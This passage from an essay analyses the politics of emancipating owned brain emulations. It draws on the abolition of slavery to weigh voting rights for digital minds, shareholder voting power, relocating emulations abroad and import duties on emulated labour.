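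There might be very few such relatives. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. If each had 50 close relatives and friends, that would be at most 50,000 out of ten billion humans, or one in 200,000. Families might also disagree about whether the copy was the person they had lost. Some could have sold the rights to it, in which case they would be owners themselves. And if later scanning methods left the original person alive, he might see his copies as a source of income.

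Hanson also assumes that the first scans happen in a world that still forbids slavery. If the ban covered emulations, voters would at first only have to keep it, rather than abolish an existing practice. Nobody would own emulations yet, so keeping the ban would cost voters only the profits they had hoped for. But Hanson says he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery would stay the same. A law written for humans also might not cover software.

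*Countries that own few emulations* would be in a position like that of British voters on slavery in Jamaica, or of the northern states on slavery in the South. Their citizens would lose little by supporting abolition, and their governments might resent a rival that grew rich on emulated labour. But a disinterested majority only helps if it has authority over the owners, as Parliament had over the colonies. Without that authority, these countries could refuse to trade, or could press a dependent government to act, as Kennedy did with Saudi Arabia. A country without emulations would probably be poorer and weaker than those with them, and it might want to attract the industry more than abolish it.

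Another country could offer emulations refuge, but their flight would hurt owners less than the flight of slaves did in Brazil. When a slave left a plantation in São Paulo, the planter lost a worker. When an emulation sends a copy of itself abroad, the owner still has the original, and his stake hardly changes unless the free copy competes with him for customers.

### Votes for the emulations themselves

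Emulations would not need the support of any of these groups if they could vote. A trillion of them would outnumber ten billion humans by a hundred to one and could free themselves at the first election. Humans might never let them vote, mainly for that reason. An owner who could accept paying $1,010 instead of $1,000 would still risk losing the entire value of his shares if emulations could vote to tax it away.

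Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss the difficulty of giving digital minds the vote in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Equal votes work among humans partly because nobody can produce a million new adult voters before an election. If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, whoever could afford the most hardware could win by making copies. A country would have to limit copying or stop giving each copy a full vote.

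Each scanned person could get one vote, shared among all of that person's copies. But a thousand originals would then have only a thousand votes, too few to matter. Alternatively, a fixed number of seats could be reserved for emulations. In the second row of the table, 44 of 100 deciders support freedom when conviction is 1. If emulations got 13 additional seats, about an eighth of the new total, and used them all to vote for freedom, it would pass by 57 to 56.

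Giving emulated workers the vote would be worthless while owners still controlled them. An owner could ask a thousand slightly different copies of a worker how they meant to vote and keep only those who would vote as the owner wanted. Seats reserved for emulated workers would then give owners more power, as the three-fifths clause did for slaveholders. The workers would therefore have to be freed before they got the vote, or at the same time.

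Supporters of emancipation might do better to leave voting out of the first law, as New York's legislators did in 1799. But freed emulations would then depend on human voters to protect their new rights.

### When a majority is willing but can't act

Even if most people wanted to free the emulations, they might not control the votes attached to the shares they had paid for. A saver in an index fund owns part of the fund, but the fund's manager usually votes its shares. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimate in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Some managers now let investors choose between voting policies, but a saver still can't instruct them to vote to free a particular group of workers.

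Managers and pension trustees also have a legal duty to look after savers' money. The missionary society that owned the Codrington plantations had the same excuse for keeping its slaves. A trustee could reasonably believe that most savers wanted the emulations freed and still fear being sued by one who didn't.

If savers voted directly instead of through a manager, large holders would still outvote small ones, because companies count votes by share, not by person. With the American distribution of shares, 90 of the 100 deciders might want to free the emulations, but 44 of them would have no vote in the company and the other 46 would have 13% of the votes between them. The ten largest holders would have the remaining 87%. The argument in *Exit versus Voice* could still work if those ten cared about emulations and each held only a small part of any one company, but it would then depend on the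 moral views of the rich rather than on how many people had small stakes.

For this reason, small shareholders have more power as citizens than as shareholders. But a company can still lobby to keep its emulations and charge the cost to all its shareholders, including those who will vote to free the emulations. London's West India lobby raised money in a similar way, through a levy on imports.

A national majority that voted to free emulations would also have to worry about owners moving them abroad. A Jamaican planter could not take his cane fields to Cuba, but a company could copy its emulations to a foreign data centre and delete the originals before the law took effect. The right to quit costs $10 a year for each worker, and avoiding that might not cover the cost of moving. A minimum wage costs $400, and avoiding that probably would. Competition between countries would therefore tend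 to limit emulations to the freedoms that cost their owners least.

A country could try to protect its law with a duty on imported work by owned emulations. Each emulation produces $1,500 of work a year, so a duty of about 0.7% would cancel a $10 advantage, and one of about 27% would cancel a $400 advantage. Britain did something similar with slave-grown sugar until consumers tired of the price. Customs officers could weigh sugar when it arrived by ship, but legal advice or software from an emulation would arrive as data, and the buyer might not know who had produced it or whether the producer was free.

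If the companies did leave, voters would lose tax revenue and the emulations would still be property. Even people with strong convictions might vote no for that reason. They would have more reason to vote yes if several countries acted together. This may be easier than it sounds, because running a trillion emulations takes enormous amounts of hardware and power, and Hanson expects most of them to live in a few dense cities. The governments of those places could agree to free most emulations, but their citizens might well have the most money invested in emulated workers.
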